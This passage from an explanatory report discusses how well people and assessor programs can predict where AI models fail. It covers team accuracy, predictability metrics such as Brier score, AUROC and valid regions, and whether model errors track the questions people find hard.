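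The experiment used photographs of everyday objects, which people usually recognize, and dog breeds, which people often confuse. It simulated human decisions from a pilot study with 4,644 labels. People alone were 65.1% accurate.

| AI adviser | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Aligned | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Complementary | 61.0% | 70.0% |
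| One model trained for team performance | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Switching between aligned and complementary | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The model trained for team performance was almost 5 points less accurate than the standard model but led to final decisions that were 1.8 points better, which supports giving up some accuracy. The switching system, by contrast, was by far the most accurate adviser, which may explain much of its advantage. Its simulated users would have done even better by accepting all of its advice. Amin and colleagues had also stopped training each model early, at about human accuracy, so that people would have something to contribute.

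The study did not test whether users could learn where the switching system fails. The system fails in some of the places where each of its two models fails, and users don't know which model is advising them. The aligned model also learns to repeat people's confident mistakes. This does no harm in the simulation, where confident people ignore the AI anyway, but real people might take the AI's agreement as confirmation.

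Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, cite a review of 106 studies in which a person and an AI together did better than either alone only 30% of the time. In their analysis, whether this happens depends on the correlation between the person's errors and the AI's, which is 1 if both fail on exactly the same cases and around 0 if their errors are unrelated. In the dosing example, the correlation is about 0.44 for the model that fails on hard cases and −0.11 for the one that fails on routine cases.

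Guo and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a team can beat its better member only if this correlation is below a threshold. When both members have the same accuracy and it is close to 50%, the threshold roughly equals that accuracy. They compared the theory with data on 4,000 human-AI pairs labelling images. The 2,153 pairs below the threshold gained 4.2% on average from working as a team, while the 1,847 pairs above it gained 0.3%, which was not distinguishable from zero.

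The formula for the threshold is of little use for accurate models. For two members who are each 80% accurate, it gives a correlation of 3.2, but correlations cannot exceed 1. Guo and colleagues say the formula is exact only when accuracy is near chance, but they use members with 75% and 80% accuracy as examples. The theorem also covers only rules that combine the two answers and their confidence scores. A doctor who knows that the model fails on old patients is also using the patient's age, so the limit does not strictly apply. The data still give developers a reason to check whether a model's errors overlap with its users' errors before making the model's errors easier to predict.

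### The objection to making a model worse

A developer may object to releasing a model that is wrong more often than necessary, even if it leads to fewer wrong decisions. One reply is that the final decision matters to patients, and in the first example users accept 8 wrong answers per 100 cases from the 90% model and 1.5 from the 85% model. But this benefit depends on users having learned where the 85% model fails. New users who accept every answer would pass on 15 errors instead of 10, as would any software that acts on the output without human review.

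A stronger version of the objection is that a developer who can describe the error region should repair it. If the model has only two possible outputs and is wrong more than half the time in some region, the developer can easily do this by reversing its answers there. But at the Marvin game's stakes, a user should override the model wherever it is wrong more than 20% of the time, and reversing its answers would make it less accurate wherever it is wrong less than 50% of the time. Sometimes only the user can see the feature that matters, such as whether a patient takes the prescribed pills. In other cases, the developer could have the model withhold its answer, which has its own drawbacks.

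Concentrating errors also changes who is affected by them. Scattered errors spread the risk, but if the error region is "old patients with high blood pressure", those patients depend entirely on their doctors remembering the rule. Marx and colleagues argue that people whose predictions depend on which model a developer chooses should have a say in the choice and be able to contest the result. On the COMPAS data, choosing among linear models within 1% of the best accuracy could change the prediction for 44% of people.

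Bansal and colleagues (2020) assumed that users accept confident advice without further thought, but they warn that this would be dangerous in practice because a model can fail in unexpected ways when conditions change. A user who has learned a simple error region and no longer checks anything outside it faces the same danger.

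## Measuring how well success and failure can be foreseen

A developer who gives up accuracy to make a model's errors more predictable needs a way to measure the gain. Researchers use "predictability" for three quantities: how well people predict whether a model will be right, how well an *assessor* predicts it, and how predictable the model feels to its users. An assessor is a separate program that estimates, before the model answers, the chance that it will succeed on an input. These quantities can differ widely for the same model, because an assessor may detect a pattern that no user has noticed, and users may feel sure of a pattern that doesn't exist.

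### Scoring predictions of success

The simplest score is the share of predictions that turn out to be right, but it means little without the base rate. If a model is 90% accurate, someone who always predicts success is right 90% of the time. Someone who flags 18 of every 100 answers as wrong, catching 8 of the 10 errors and raising 10 false alarms, is right only 88% of the time. But in the Marvin game, the second person would earn 2.9 cents a round by overriding the flagged answers, while the first would earn 2 cents by accepting every answer.

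Other scores use probabilities instead of yes-or-no predictions. The *Brier score* is the average of

(*a* − *v*)²,

where *a* is the predicted chance of success and *v* is 1 if the model succeeds and 0 if it fails. Perfect predictions score 0, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. Someone who always gives the model's average accuracy, *q*, scores *q*(1 − *q*). That is 0.09 for a 90% accurate model and 0.25 for a 50% accurate one, so Brier scores for models of different accuracy are hard to compare. Winkler's score corrects for this by giving 0 to a predictor that always states the average and 1 to a perfect one.

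The *AUROC* is the same measure as the AUC in earlier sections. Here it measures how well an assessor ranks the inputs that the model gets right above those it gets wrong. Only the ranking matters, so an assessor that predicts a 99% chance of success for every input the model gets right and 98% for every input it gets wrong has a perfect AUROC of 1, even though its estimates for the failures are far too high.

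### Why performance has to count too

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* measures a system's unpredictability by the lowest average loss that any predictor from a chosen family can achieve, where the loss could be the Brier score. That loss is 0 both for a model that always fails and for one that always succeeds, so ranking by predictability alone would rank a useless model equal to a perfect one. Randomness in a model's successes limits how low the loss can go. If a model succeeds on 70% of inputs purely at random, the best prediction is a 70% chance of success every time, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.21.

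*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) combines the two qualities by scoring a language model and an assessor as a pair. The assessor estimates the model's chance of success on each input, and the user rejects inputs whose estimate falls below a threshold. The *accuracy-rejection curve* plots the model's accuracy on the remaining inputs against the share rejected, across all thresholds. The *predictably valid region* is the share of inputs that the user can accept while keeping the model's error rate on them under a chosen limit. A model that always fails has no such region, however well the assessor predicts its failures.

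In their example, two systems answer the same questions. System A is right 66% of the time, and its assessor has a Brier score of 0.132. System B is right 50% of the time, but its assessor scores 0.029. An assessor that always predicted the system's average accuracy would score 0.224 for A and 0.25 for B, so A's assessor reduces the error by about 41% and B's by about 88%. B has the larger predictably valid region whether the user tolerates errors in 1%, 5% or 10% of accepted answers.

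The order changes if the user tolerates more errors. With an error limit of 34%, the user can accept all of A's answers, but even a perfect assessor could accept only about 76% of B's, because the region can't be larger than the model's accuracy divided by one minus the limit. So which system is better depends on the stakes, as in the previous section.

### What simple assessors can do

Pacchiardi and colleagues used the results of 41 language models on 11,383 MMLU-Pro questions. For each model, they trained 12 assessors. Each assessor converted the text of a question into a list of numbers, by one of four methods, then used a standard classifier to estimate the model's chance of success from those numbers. Under the benchmark's rules, assessors can't see the model's answer, partly because a persuasive wrong answer could mislead them.

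Most of the 492 pairs did about as well as guessing, and the best assessors had an AUROC of about 0.7. With an error limit of 20%, the best pairs had large valid regions, which is unsurprising because the best model was 75% accurate overall. The regions were much smaller at limits of 10% and 5%, and close to zero for every assessor at stricter limits.

A calculation for a 75% accurate model shows why the drop is so steep. The table assumes that the assessor's scores follow one bell curve for successes and another of equal width for failures.

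| AUROC of the assessor | Valid region at 20% error | At 10% error | At 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (guessing) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 82% | 24% | 3% |
| 0.84 | 92% | 65% | 39% |
| 1 (perfect) | 94% | 83% | 79% |

An assessor with an AUROC of 0.7 is nearly as good as a perfect one if the user tolerates a 20% error rate but nearly useless if they tolerate 5%, so a developer who reports only the AUROC hides this difference.

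The researchers then tested the assessors, without retraining them, on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 5,761 difficult questions of other kinds. The valid regions were smaller, the probabilities were less well calibrated, and different pairs ranked highest. The top of the ranking changed partly because the three GPT-4o models, including the most accurate model on MMLU-Pro, had no results on BIG-Bench Hard. But the assessors' own scores also fell, so what they had learned about one test carried over poorly to another.

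### Demand levels that people can read

People cannot interpret the numbers that these assessors use. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) instead describes each question by how much it demands of whoever answers it, using 18 scales that run from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how long it takes. A 19th number gives the chance that a guess would be wrong.

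For example, a story in which Anne secretly moves a marble and Sally then looks for it may be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample and then reached a consensus. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with theirs, so the model seems to apply the scales roughly as people do.

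The researchers ran 15 language models on the questions and estimated each model's ability on each scale. A model's ability is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions where no other demand is higher. The largest Llama 3.1 model scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. Anyone can compare a model's abilities with a new question's demands by hand. For example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the question demands more of the second ability than the model has.

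To make more exact predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on the 19 numbers. They compared it with a random forest that used numbers derived from the question's words, and with a Llama model that they fine-tuned to predict success from the text. The calibration error in the table is the typical gap between the predicted chance of success and the actual success rate.

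| Assessor | AUROC, familiar tasks | Calibration error | AUROC, new tasks | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.839 | 0.011 | 0.810 | 0.022 |
| Numbers from the words | 0.805 | 0.032 | 0.740 | 0.047 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.840 | 0.043 | 0.788 | 0.075 |

The assessor based on demand levels did as well as the fine-tuned one on familiar tasks and better on new ones. Training it took 4 seconds for each language model, not counting the time needed to rate the questions, while training the fine-tuned assessor took 300 hours on a graphics processor. On entirely new benchmarks, the demand-based assessor's AUROC fell to 0.75, and the AUROCs of the other two fell far more.

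These figures look much better than PredictaBoard's, but the questions also differ. The assessor that used only numbers from the words reached 0.805 here, while similar assessors on MMLU-Pro reached about 0.7 at best. Zhou and colleagues' collection mixes very easy benchmarks with very hard ones, which probably makes successes easier to tell from failures. An AUROC measures how well an assessor did on one set of questions, and the same assessor may be much less useful to someone who asks mostly hard ones.

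*Nature* published the study in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*. Other researchers have since redefined the levels. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), the level depends on the share of the world's population that would succeed, estimated with the help of a language model. On a base-10 scale, a question that 1 person in 100 could answer would be level 2.

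Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, apply the approach to jobs. They compare an AI system to a high jumper. We can predict an athlete's next jump better if we know that the athlete clears any bar up to two metres than if we know that the athlete cleared 85% of past attempts. Such an athlete would have perfect *difficulty concordance*, which means succeeding at everything below some level of difficulty and failing at everything above it. They asked 410 employees which abilities their work requires rather than what AI can do, because people know their own work better than they know AI, and their work changes more slowly. The answers give only the relative importance of each ability, so they can suggest where to try a system but not whether it will succeed.

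### How well people predict

The best-known test of how well people can predict a model's successes and failures is *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023), a game on the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini's website. Players see a series of questions and estimate how likely GPT-4, as first released, is to answer each one correctly. The score is the *log loss*, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the player gave to what actually happened, so lower scores are better. A player who always says 50% scores 0.69 per question.

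Players did much worse than 0.69. Other players' losses averaged about 1.40 across the 28 questions on the results page from one round of Carlini's game. Their average loss was below 0.69 on only two questions, naming the capital of France and a calculus problem. Drawing the word "hello" out of keyboard characters had the highest average loss, at 2.39.

We can't tell from the published losses whether players knew little about GPT-4 or were overconfident, because log loss punishes overconfidence severely. A wrong answer given with the greatest certainty on the results page has a loss of 6.9, so players who were always that certain and were right four times out of five would average about 1.38. The questions were probably also harder to predict than ordinary ones, since Carlini invites players to submit examples that reveal surprising strengths and weaknesses.

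Newer tests have given mixed results. In *SciPredict* (2026), language models and human experts predicted the results of scientific experiments. The models' confidence ratings were poor predictors of whether they were right, but the experts' ratings of difficulty and feasibility clearly tracked how often the models answered correctly. People can evidently foresee something about where models fail, at least in a field they know.

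*When 159,973 Humans*, the company Recall's account of its own prediction contest, reports that the crowd predicted GPT-5's ethical behaviour better than its technical skills. The forecasts were about whole skills, so they give little evidence of how well people can predict results on single inputs.

In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), people did badly when they had to predict a chatbot's behaviour from its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to it. Reading the chatbot's replies did not help, and their prediction errors grew. A display based on the model's internal activity improved their predictions, especially when it tracked the whole conversation. The participants predicted how the chatbot would behave, not whether it would be right, but the result suggests that people may not learn a system's habits simply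 by using it.

### Predicting agents

An agent carries out a task over many steps, so a user may lose hours if it fails. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) includes forecasts by twelve of its coauthors of how likely their agent was to write a paper that met their highest standard. They knew how the agent worked but not which research questions it would get. Two gave it 10% or less, five said 20–30%, four said 40–60%, and one said 95%, so some of these specialists were far off whether or not the agent succeeded.

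Programs can do better on coding tasks. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) adapts *item response theory*, which educational testers use to estimate pupils' ability and questions' difficulty from the same set of results. The method treats an agent's ability as depending on its language model and the software around it, and a task's difficulty as depending on features such as the problem statement, so it can make predictions about a task that no agent has tried. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports that the method reached an AUROC of 0.841 on new tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and 0.786 when it used only the problem statement.

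The latter study examines whether such scores also reflect what happens in a particular attempt. An assessor that knows only which tasks are hard can have a high AUROC without being able to predict which of two attempts at the same task will fail. Knowing the difficulty is enough for a user to decide whether to hand over a task, but not whether to stop an agent halfway. Signs of trouble, such as a long run, can also mislead. In 9,374 runs by coding agents, an agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, but the pattern often reversed in comparisons between different agents on the same task.

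The available data include few repeated attempts. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) draws on 5,230 tasks and 497 agents, each a combination of model and software, but averages only 1.2 attempts per agent at each task. One failure may mean that the task is too hard for the agent or that the agent was unlucky.

Agents are poor judges of their own work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% chance of success. At that success rate, always predicting 77% would give a Brier score of 0.47, compared with 0.17 for always predicting 22% (lower is better). Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews afterwards, although the difference was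 not always significant. Asking the agent to look for bugs gave the best calibration.

Recent models still overestimate how well they have done. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, each model read the log of its own run and forecast the run's hidden score. Every model's forecasts were too high on average, by 13 points for Beam 1.0 and 40 points for Gemini 4 Argon.

*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) reports that a model's estimate of a question's difficulty predicts another model's performance about as well as the first model's. The estimate may therefore reflect how hard the question is for models in general. Such an estimate can warn users about hard questions, but it will miss errors peculiar to the model.

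### Feeling able to predict

*Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) introduces a questionnaire that measures how predictable a system seems to its users. Users rate six statements from 1 to 7, and the score is the average. Two statements concern predictability overall, such as "The system behaves in a predictable manner." Two concern whether the user has seen enough responses to know what to expect. The last two cover whether the system's behaviour follows a consistent pattern and whether the user can tell the reasons for it. The questionnaire is meant to distinguish a user's lack of experience from randomness in the system, though a single overall score also fits the answers.

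The first study tested the scale on 200 people with a program that classified shapes, and the second on another 200 with a program that judged whether a text was positive or negative. The second study varied how random the program was and whether it explained its outputs. Explanations changed how predictable the program felt but not how well people predicted it. When the program was more random, people predicted it less well, but it did not feel less predictable to them.

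People with higher questionnaire scores tended to predict better, while greater trust was associated with worse predictions. But a developer who relied on the questionnaire alone could mistake a persuasive explanation for a learnable error region, and would miss the damage done by noise. Schuff and colleagues also measured whether people could predict the program's output rather than its errors. A user may know that a program will call a sarcastic review positive without realizing that this is wrong.

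### Can a person learn what an assessor predicts?

If an assessor can predict a model's errors, those errors have a pattern, but a person may not be able to use it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines predictability relative to a family of predictors and their budget of data, memory and computing. With no limits on the family or the budget, anything without randomness is perfectly predictable, even if no human could work out the pattern.

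The same definition can describe a human learner if the family contains only rules a person can remember. The budget is then the number of conditions in the rule, which corresponds to parsimony, and the remaining loss reflects stochasticity. The gap between the best short rule and the best assessor would measure how much of the pattern users cannot learn.

Users may be able to learn part of what PredictaBoard's assessors learned. The assessor with the largest valid region at 20% error made its most overconfident predictions about short questions, many of which looked straightforward. Its most underconfident predictions were about very long questions, often on law or engineering. It seems to have treated length and subject as signs of difficulty, both of which users can notice. But its worst mistakes were on questions where these signs were misleading, so a user who followed the same rule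 would make the same mistakes.

Demand levels are a better candidate. Zhou and colleagues found that six of them predicted success about as well as the full set. But six scales with six levels each allow 46,656 combinations, and a random forest can treat many of these differently. Players in the Marvin experiments already did worse with two conjunctions than with one. A user would be more likely to remember a rule like "it fails when the logic gets harder than level 4", but Zhou and colleagues did not test how well people predict with one.

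A rule like this would work better on some scales than on others. As questions demand more attention, models go from mostly succeeding to mostly failing over a narrow range of levels, so a cut-off separates successes from failures fairly cleanly. Success declines more gradually as questions demand more knowledge of the social sciences, so successes and failures stay mixed on both sides of any cut-off. Users would also have to judge the level of each question themselves, without the detailed descriptions and examples that GPT-4o had.

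People may be slow to learn even a simple pattern. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants revised their beliefs about an AI's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs from evidence. They handed over more decisions to the AI when they expected it to be right. *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024) proposes that people also start with the wrong expectations, because they judge AI with the ideas they use to predict other people.

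A developer can show users the assessor's estimate for each input so that they don't have to learn the pattern of successes and failures themselves, but these estimates are less reliable on unfamiliar tasks. To find out whether people can learn this pattern, researchers would have to let them watch a model succeed and fail, ask them to predict its results on new questions, and score them on the same questions as the assessor. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest this comparison for future work.

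## Whether language models fail on what people find hard

An assessor can learn a model's error region from thousands of marked answers, but a new user has to start with a guess. People judge the chance of success by how hard a question looks, so they naturally guess that a language model gets easy questions right and begins to fail as they get harder. For example, they would expect a model that can add 50-digit numbers to be able to add four-digit ones, as a person could.

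The rule "it fails on anything harder than this" would be an excellent error boundary for users, because it has only one condition and they could apply it to subjects on which they have never seen the model fail. They would only have to find out how hard a question the model can handle.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) uses addition to show what happens when users guess wrongly about where a model will fail. Early language models failed at sums like 20 + 183, so nobody used them for addition. Later models could add numbers with 50 digits or more, which gave people reason to start using them as calculators. A user who does so may be baffled when the model fails at "Add 3913 and 92". Although the later models are far more accurate, users can no longer tell which sums they will get right.

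Errors on easy tasks can also make people distrust a system on tasks it does well. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson found in 2006 that people lost trust in automated aids that failed on tasks people found easy. This is reasonable if people assume that success falls with difficulty, because an error on an easy task then suggests that the system can't do anything harder. But the effect may depend on the setting, since Anthis and colleagues found no clear penalty for errors on easy diagrams.

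### Measuring difficulty concordance

The high jumper in the previous section, who clears every bar up to two metres and none above it, has perfect difficulty concordance. To measure how close a language model comes to this, Zhou and colleagues use a metric called *generality*, which Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) introduced in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. Let ψ(*h*) be the share of questions of difficulty *h* that the model gets right. Then

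capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*

moment: *M* = ∫ *h* · ψ(*h*) d*h*

spread: *S* = √(2*M* − Ψ²)

generality: Γ = 1/*S*.

Capability, Ψ, is the area under the curve of success against difficulty. The moment, *M*, gives more weight to successes on harder questions. For a given capability, the moment is smallest when all the successes are on the easiest questions. In that case 2*M* equals Ψ², so the spread is zero and generality is infinite. If the model fails on some easy questions and succeeds on the same number of hard ones, the moment and the spread rise and generality falls.

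Suppose questions range in difficulty from 0 to 10, with equally many at every level, and four models are each 80% accurate overall. The "threshold" model gets everything right up to level 8 and everything wrong above it. The "even" model is right 80% of the time at every level. The "sloping" model's accuracy falls steadily from 90% on the easiest questions to 70% on the hardest. The "reversed" model gets everything wrong below level 2 and everything else right.

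The rank correlation in the table compares difficulty with the success rate across 30 equal bins. A value of −1 means success falls from each bin to the next harder one. The last column shows how a user would score under the Marvin game's payoffs by overriding the hardest fifth of the questions and accepting the rest.

| Model | Rank correlation | Spread | Generality | Cents per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
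| Threshold | −0.69 | 0 | infinite | 3.2 |
| Sloping | −1 | 3.56 | 0.28 | 0.3 |
| Even | none | 4 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Reversed | +0.69 | 5.66 | 0.18 | −0.8 |

Correlation measures whether success declines as questions get harder, while concordance measures whether it drops all at once. The sloping model has the strongest possible correlation, but it is nearly as hard to use as the even model because errors and successes are mixed at every level of difficulty. The threshold model has a weaker correlation because its success rate is constant within each of the two zones, but the user's natural guess earns far more with it than with any of the other three models.

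Users can learn a model's error region even when concordance is low. A user who discovered that the reversed model fails only on the easiest fifth could also earn 3.2 cents a round. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe an agent that fails at every level of difficulty, but only because it gets every problem in one domain wrong. A problem's domain predicts this agent's failures much better than the problem's difficulty does. In Anthis and colleagues' terms, concordance measures alignment with what people expect, and users can still reach clarity in another way.

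The metric depends on both the units of difficulty and the model's accuracy, which matters when comparing models. The even model's generality would be 0.025 instead of 0.25 if difficulty ran from 0 to 100. A model that is right 5% of the time at every level has a generality of 0.46, and one that is right 50% of the time at every level has 0.2, although difficulty doesn't help predict where either one fails. A model's generality can therefore fall just because its accuracy improves from very poor to mediocre.

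Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give a normalized version that avoids both problems. It is 1 for the threshold model, 0 for the even one and −1 for the reversed one. People score well below 1. Among 496 people who solved mazes, with difficulty calculated from each maze's structure, the average was 0.31, and 13% scored below zero because they did worse on the easier mazes. On letter-series puzzles, 48 people averaged 0.45. Two simple programs that looked for arithmetic progressions solved some difficult series but missed easier ones that followed other patterns, and their generality was lower than most people's.

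### The GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models

Zhou and colleagues tested 32 language models released between 2020 and 2023: ten of OpenAI's GPT models, ten of Meta's LLaMA models and twelve from BLOOM, an open project. Some were "raw" models, trained only to continue text. The others were "shaped-up" models, trained further to follow instructions, often with human feedback. The researchers used five sets of questions and, for each set, found a sign of how difficult a question was.

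| Set | Task | Sign of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of 1 to 100 digits | How many times a digit has to be carried |
| Anagrams | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | Number of letters |
| Locality | Name the largest city within a given distance of another | How little known the given city is |
| Science | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | Human judgments of difficulty |
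| Transforms | Reformat or edit information, such as a schedule | Amount of text and of change needed |

In the first of two human studies, people estimated how hard such questions were. The researchers chose the signs of difficulty that best matched these expectations and converted them to a common scale from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail. Unscrambling "efe" scores 18, adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores 35, and a 16-letter anagram scores 97. Few later studies measure expectations like this. Most record how many people solved a question, which can differ from how hard it looks.

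The models answered 15 phrasings of every question, all taken from or inspired by sources such as textbooks and exams. This produced about 4.2 million answers, which a program marked as correct, incorrect or avoidant.

All the models became less accurate as questions got harder for people, and the correlation between difficulty and accuracy was high except for BLOOM on addition. But there was almost no level of difficulty at which users could rely on a model completely. The one exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect on questions of low to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor, GPT-3.5 Turbo, mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones.

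These models resembled the sloping model more than the threshold model. Users would have been right to expect more errors on harder questions, but they could not have found a difficulty level below which they didn't need to check the answers.

Rephrasing the questions did not create a level of difficulty at which the models were reliably correct either. The shaped-up models were less sensitive to wording, but some phrasings that worked well on hard questions produced more errors on easy ones. A user who tunes a prompt on hard questions could therefore make the model worse on easy ones without noticing.

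In the second human study, participants judged whether the models' answers were correct. They often accepted wrong answers, including on questions they could recognize as hard. The models' errors and the participants' mistakes were both rare enough to leave a safe zone only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. These answers are easy to verify, since anyone can check whether a word uses the given letters. On the other tasks, expecting an error was not enough to help people find it. As in the experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues, people caught errors mainly where they could easily judge the answer themselves.

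Zhou and colleagues also report that the shaped-up models were less concordant than the raw ones. The accuracy effect described above may explain part of this, because the raw models were right less often and a model that fails at almost everything has a small spread. The finding about easy questions comes directly from the accuracy at each difficulty level, so it doesn't depend on the metric.

The researchers suggest that this happens because developers add more difficult material to the training data and aim for high benchmark scores, in which a correct answer to a hard question counts as much as one to an easy question. Further training also penalized hedging, and later models gave wrong answers in many cases where earlier models had given no answer. The researchers propose adding concordance to the training objective.

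The study has three limitations. Most participants were not experts, so many of the questions counted as very hard would be routine for a specialist. The researchers did not know how often people use each phrasing. None of the 32 models used external tools or the long chains of reasoning that later became standard.

In an online addendum, Zhou and colleagues added examples from four newer models, including OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. o1-preview unscrambled "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved a very difficult question about city locations but missed a much simpler one whose answer was Munich. These examples show that newer models, including reasoning models, could still solve hard questions and miss easier ones. The researchers picked the pairs to illustrate this problem, so we can't tell from them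 how common it was.

### What more reasoning does

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) measured how human and model difficulty change when a model reasons for longer. They used problems from the AMC, a mathematics competition for school students, whose results show how hard each problem is for people. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, attempted the problems at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

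Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a *probe*, a simple formula that estimates a model's chance of success from its internal activity before it starts to answer. The correlation between the probe's estimates of difficulty and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 at low effort to about 0.45 at high effort. They conclude that human and model difficulty diverge as a model gets better at problems that people find hard.

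This doesn't mean that the model had begun to fail on easy problems. Even a perfectly concordant model becomes less correlated with human difficulty as it improves. For the threshold model, the size of the rank correlation between difficulty and success on individual questions is

√(3*a*(1 − *a*)),

where *a* is its accuracy. If accuracy rises from 80% to 95%, the correlation weakens from 0.69 to 0.38, although all the errors are still on the hardest questions. When a model gets nearly everything right, few failures remain for difficulty to predict.

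The probe also became less accurate, as the correlation between its estimates and the model's actual success rate fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.40 at high effort. Noisier estimates tend to correlate less with anything, including human difficulty. The researchers ran GPT-OSS only five times on each problem, which gives a coarse success rate and makes it harder to study a model that usually succeeds.

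A second result supports their conclusion better. At all three levels of effort, the probe predicted the model's failures more accurately than human difficulty did. So the model has weaknesses that follow some pattern other than what students find hard. Signs of these weaknesses are present inside the model before it starts its answer, but users see only the question and the answer.

Users may also see how long the model takes to answer. GPT-OSS wrote more on problems that students found hard, even when it could solve them reliably, and this tendency grew with reasoning effort. Lugoloobi and colleagues therefore interpret length as a sign of human difficulty rather than of the model's chance of failing. But long answers were also correct less often, so a user who treats a long wait as a warning would be partly right.

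### Models represent human difficulty internally

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) found in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* that language models have information about what people find easy, so a lack of it does not explain why models might fail on easy questions. They trained probes on the internal activity of up to 60 models to predict how difficult AMC problems are for students. The best predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the students' results, and predictions from larger models tended to be better.

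Probes did much worse at predicting which school maths problems were hard for language models in general, with a best correlation of 0.58. The two sets contained different problems, which may explain some of the gap.

The researchers then tracked one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, during reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Its accuracy on a maths test rose from 65% to 76%. Its representation of how hard problems are for people held steady or grew stronger, and checkpoints where this representation was stronger tended to be more accurate, even after accounting for general progress during training. Its representation of how hard problems are for language models weakened, by up to half in some layers.

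So training can improve a model without erasing its information about human difficulty. But this evidence is about what the model represents, not where it fails. GPT-OSS also kept a strong representation of human difficulty at every level of effort (correlations of 0.83 to 0.84), while its predicted failures matched human difficulty less and less.

### The same puzzles for people and models

Researchers can test whether errors on easy questions persist by giving people and models the same questions and comparing the results item by item. In *The Shared Word*, Van Noord and Voors (2026) did this with Dutch word puzzles. Each puzzle gives three clues to different senses of one word. For example, a football coach, a drink similar to eggnog and a profession all lead to *advocaat*. Three native speakers attempted each of the 200 test puzzles, and people were right 54% of the time.

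The table gives error rates for puzzles grouped by how many of the three people solved them. GPT-4o dates from November 2024 and GPT-5.6 Sol from July 2026.

| Model | Nobody (43 puzzles) | One person (47) | Two people (53) | All three (57) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 78.7% | 66.7% | 58.5% | 44.2% |
| GPT-4o | 68.2% | 54.6% | 37.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | 53.5% | 36.5% | 24.2% | 12.6% |
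| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 27.5% | 9.6% | 6.6% | 4.7% |

Sol with maximum reasoning made 60% fewer errors than GPT-4o on the puzzles that nobody solved (the hardest) and 79% fewer on those that everybody solved (the easiest). The hardest group accounted for about a third of GPT-4o's errors and just over half of Sol's. In percentage points, the improvement looks like what Zhou and colleagues saw, with a gain of 41 points on the hardest puzzles and 17 on the easiest. However, GPT-4o could not have gained more than 22 points on the easiest puzzles.

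Reasoning had a similar effect, removing 63% of Sol's errors on the easiest puzzles and 49% on the hardest. On this test, better models and longer reasoning both left a larger share of the remaining errors on puzzles that people find hard, but the error rate on easy puzzles never reached zero.

People and models may find the same puzzles hard partly because both do better when the answer is a common word. The answer's frequency in Dutch news correlated with success at 0.45 for the models and 0.34 for people. Sol's wrong answers were rarely absurd. In one run, about half of its genuine errors fitted two of the three clues, so a user who checked only the first two could easily accept them.

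Human difficulty still matched the models' errors too loosely to be much use as an error boundary. Under the Marvin game's payoffs, a player who accepted everything from Sol would earn 1.75 cents a round. A player who knew which puzzles all three people had failed, and overrode Sol on those, would earn 2.07 cents. A player who knew every error would earn 3.55 cents. With GPT-4o, the player should accept nothing, because its error rate was above the break-even point of 20% even on the easiest puzzles.

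### Easy for people, hard for models

The match between what people find hard and where models fail is weaker on other tasks. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, used the Spelling Bee, a *New York Times* game in which players make words from seven letters and must include one particular letter. They compared the results of 10,000 players on each of 58 puzzles with those of 39 combinations of model and settings across Qwen3 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini.

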